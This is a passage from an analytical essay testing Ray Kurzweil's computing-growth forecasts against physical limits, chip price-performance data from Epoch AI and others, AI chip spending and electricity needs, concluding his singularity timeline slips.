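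Kurzweil did not expect computing to approach such limits in this century, but the formula he fitted to his price data implies that it will, at least for a computer of fixed size. According to the formula, $1,000 will buy Lloyd's one-kilogram maximum in about 2090. By 2100 it will buy 10^58 calculations per second, which would take more than 40,000 metric tons of matter, all of it turned into energy. The solar system has that much matter, but it is very hard to see how anyone could sell it for $1,000. Ordinary exponential growth would take much longer to reach the limit. Lloyd calculated that laptops would need about 250 more years of Moore's law, which he thought highly unlikely to last that long.

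Researchers disagree about how much physical limits matter for machine intelligence. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, lists them among his reasons for doubting runaway growth, and sees little reason to assume that the limits on intelligence lie far above the human level. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that the limits may be too far away to matter in practice. Yampolskiy is probably right about raw speed, since even the figure for ordinary matter is 10^24 times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain.

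Walsh has a better argument, based on the difficulty of the problems. Suppose an engineer has to find the right setting for a row of switches by trying every combination. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, so doubling the computing power allows only one more switch. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations since it began, which isn't enough to try every setting of 400 switches. A laptop might be able to solve the problem with a better method, but someone would have to think of that method first.

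### Why exponential growth has to end

A civilization that has improved its computers as far as physics allows can still grow by using more matter. It can't reach that matter faster than light, however. After t years of expansion it occupies at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. If matter is spread evenly on average, then

total computation ≤ constant × t³

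Cubic growth is fast at first, but its percentage rate keeps falling. The maximum rate is 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. To double its computation, the civilization has to expand for another 26% of the time it has already been expanding. After a million years, the next doubling takes 260,000 years. Any exponential, however slow, eventually overtakes t³, so computation can't grow exponentially forever.

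If idea creation (dW/dt) is proportional to computation, as the equivalence claim holds, it also can grow no faster than t³, and the stock of knowledge (W) can grow no faster than t⁴. The actual limit is tighter because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

The speed of light also limits how quickly the parts of a large computer can communicate. Sandberg notes that the faster a system thinks, the longer its internal delays seem to it. A signal takes at least a fifteenth of a second to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side. For Kurzweil's scientists, who think a million times faster than people, that delay would feel like 18 or 19 hours. They could work alone at full speed, but communicating with colleagues abroad would seem as slow as exchanging letters.

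None of this prevents a singularity in Kurzweil's sense, which needs only a few decades of very fast growth. We can already test that part of his forecast because some of his dates have passed.

### What $1,000 buys

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. To check this, we have to decide what counts as a calculation. Scientists often use 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. AI programs make do with 16-bit numbers, accurate to three or four digits, and increasingly with 8-bit or 4-bit ones. A chip can do many more calculations per second on the shorter numbers. Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, and has used the result to measure the average performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter. Dividing its figures by 16 gives the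 number of 16-bit operations:

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Early 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's fitted curve | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| AI chips, 16-bit operations | 3.5 × 10^13 | At most 9 × 10^13 |
| Shortfall | About 300-fold | At least 1,200-fold |

If prices have stayed on the same trend, $1,000 buys about 1.2 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second in October 2026. Kurzweil's curve has passed 10^17 calculations per second for the same price. The chips would fall far short of the curve even if every bit counted as a separate calculation.

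The comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil, because he used constant dollars and prices have risen by roughly 80% since 2001. Correcting for inflation would less than double the chips' computing power per dollar. In other respects the comparison favors him, because the chip figures are theoretical peaks and leave out the rest of the computer.

A detail in Kurzweil's essay gives his forecast a better defense. His figures from 2000 onward count the simple operations of a neural network, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional processor's. On that reading, he predicted no more than about 2 × 10^14 conventional calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. A $269 graphics card from that year, AMD's RX 7600, performs about 22 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 8 × 10^13 for $1,000, which is within a factor of three of his prediction.

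This defense works for the forecast about ordinary computing, but not for the one about brains. The table includes AI chips, which are the specialized neural-network hardware Kurzweil had in mind. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, adding 16-bit arithmetic and special circuits for neural networks made Nvidia's chips roughly ten times faster at this work. Kurzweil was counting on a speedup of at least 100 times.

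### Is the doubling time still shrinking?

Kurzweil's claim of a double exponential depends less on any single date than on the doubling time, which has to keep getting shorter:

| Measure of computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Computers in the 1980s and 1990s | 1.2 years |
| Graphics chips of all kinds, 2006 to 2021 | 2.5 years |
| Graphics chips used for machine learning, 2006 to 2021 | 2.1 years |
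| Nvidia datacenter chips since the mid-2000s, 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia datacenter chips since the mid-2000s, 16-bit | 2.0 years |
| AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025, adjusted for number format | 1.7 years |
| **Kurzweil's curve in 2000** | **1.2 years** |
| **Kurzweil's curve in 2023** | **0.9 years** |

The first row comes from AI Impacts, which interprets Nordhaus's data as showing a tenfold gain every four years. The next two rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. Kurzweil's curve exactly matched the rate of improvement at the end of the twentieth century, but the doubling time has since lengthened, whereas his curve predicted that it would shrink.

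The 1.7-year figure is weak evidence of a new acceleration, because it covers only three years and the gains came in a burst. Performance per dollar hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Some of the recent progress comes from using shorter numbers. Going from 16 bits to 4 lets a chip do at least four times as many operations, but 4 bits can be halved only twice more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's account of its progress, which mixes number formats in this way, gives nearly double the growth rate they measured.

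*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price-performance* supports Kurzweil's position. It adds the RX 7600 to his chart, finds that the trend continued "essentially unabated" through 2023, and concludes that doubling times of two or three years are a poor guide to the future. However, the card falls short of the curve by a factor of more than 100. This gap looks small because the chart's vertical scale is logarithmic and covers 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, which puts the card only about a tenth of the chart's height below the curve.

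Whether growth has sped up also depends on the comparison. From 2000 to the RX 7600, computing performance doubled about every 1.5 years, which is faster than the twentieth-century average of about 2.1 years but slower than the 1990s. Growth has therefore accelerated between the two eras as a whole, but slowed since the year Kurzweil made his forecast. It did not reach the doubling every 11 months that his curve required by 2023. His long-run claim could still recover, because his historical data include slow periods and he expects a new technology, such as three-dimensional circuits, to take over whenever an old one runs out.

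Progress has also been very uneven, which is a problem for any single measure of computation. On Nvidia datacenter chips with few circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, 64-bit performance per dollar has grown by only 5% a year, a doubling time of 14 years. The top chips have even lost 64-bit speed since 2022, because Nvidia used the space for AI. A climate scientist who needs accurate arithmetic has therefore gained much less than an AI company. Per dollar, the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory has grown by about 8% a year, so many programs can't reach the peak speeds in the table.

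### Cheaper chips or more money?

AI companies have far more computation than they had in 2023, partly because chips are better value and partly because they buy more of them. Epoch AI's sales estimates, in 2025 dollars, make it possible to separate the two:

| Year | Spent on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
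| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

Over the two years, the computing power companies bought annually grew about 12-fold. On a logarithmic scale, nearly two-thirds of that growth came from higher spending. Kurzweil expected cheaper computing to account for most of the growth.

Expensive supercomputers can reach a computing milestone long before the same power becomes affordable. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would match a human brain by 2010. The fastest machines reached his figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2012, using 64-bit numbers, but each cost around $100 million or more. If the computing power that $1,000 buys grows by 49% a year, it won't reach that many 16-bit operations per second until about 2039.

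Spending can't keep growing like this for long. Even at 2025's growth rate, which was much lower than 2024's, in about 13 years companies would be spending more on AI chips than the whole world economy now produces. Prices might fall faster if chips became less scarce. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, largely because Google pays close to the cost of production while Nvidia's customers also pay its profit margin. Competition could pass that saving on to everyone, but this would be a one-time drop in price.

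Electricity is a nearer limit. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts and cost about $26,000 in 2025. If other chips draw about as much power for their price, those sold in 2025 need roughly 5 gigawatts, the output of five large nuclear reactors, not counting cooling. If companies keep tripling the computing power they buy each year, and chips do 55% more computation per watt each year, the electricity needed for each year's new chips would roughly double annually. By 2031, the chips sold since the start of 2025 would need more electricity than the United States now uses.

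All this pushes back Kurzweil's date for the singularity. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second in the mid-2040s. If performance per dollar keeps growing at 49% a year, that won't happen until about 2095. He also assumed that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Spending a hundred times as much, which is close to everything the world produces, would bring the same total computing power forward by less than 12 years. These dates don't account for better algorithms, but neither does Kurzweil's date of 2045.
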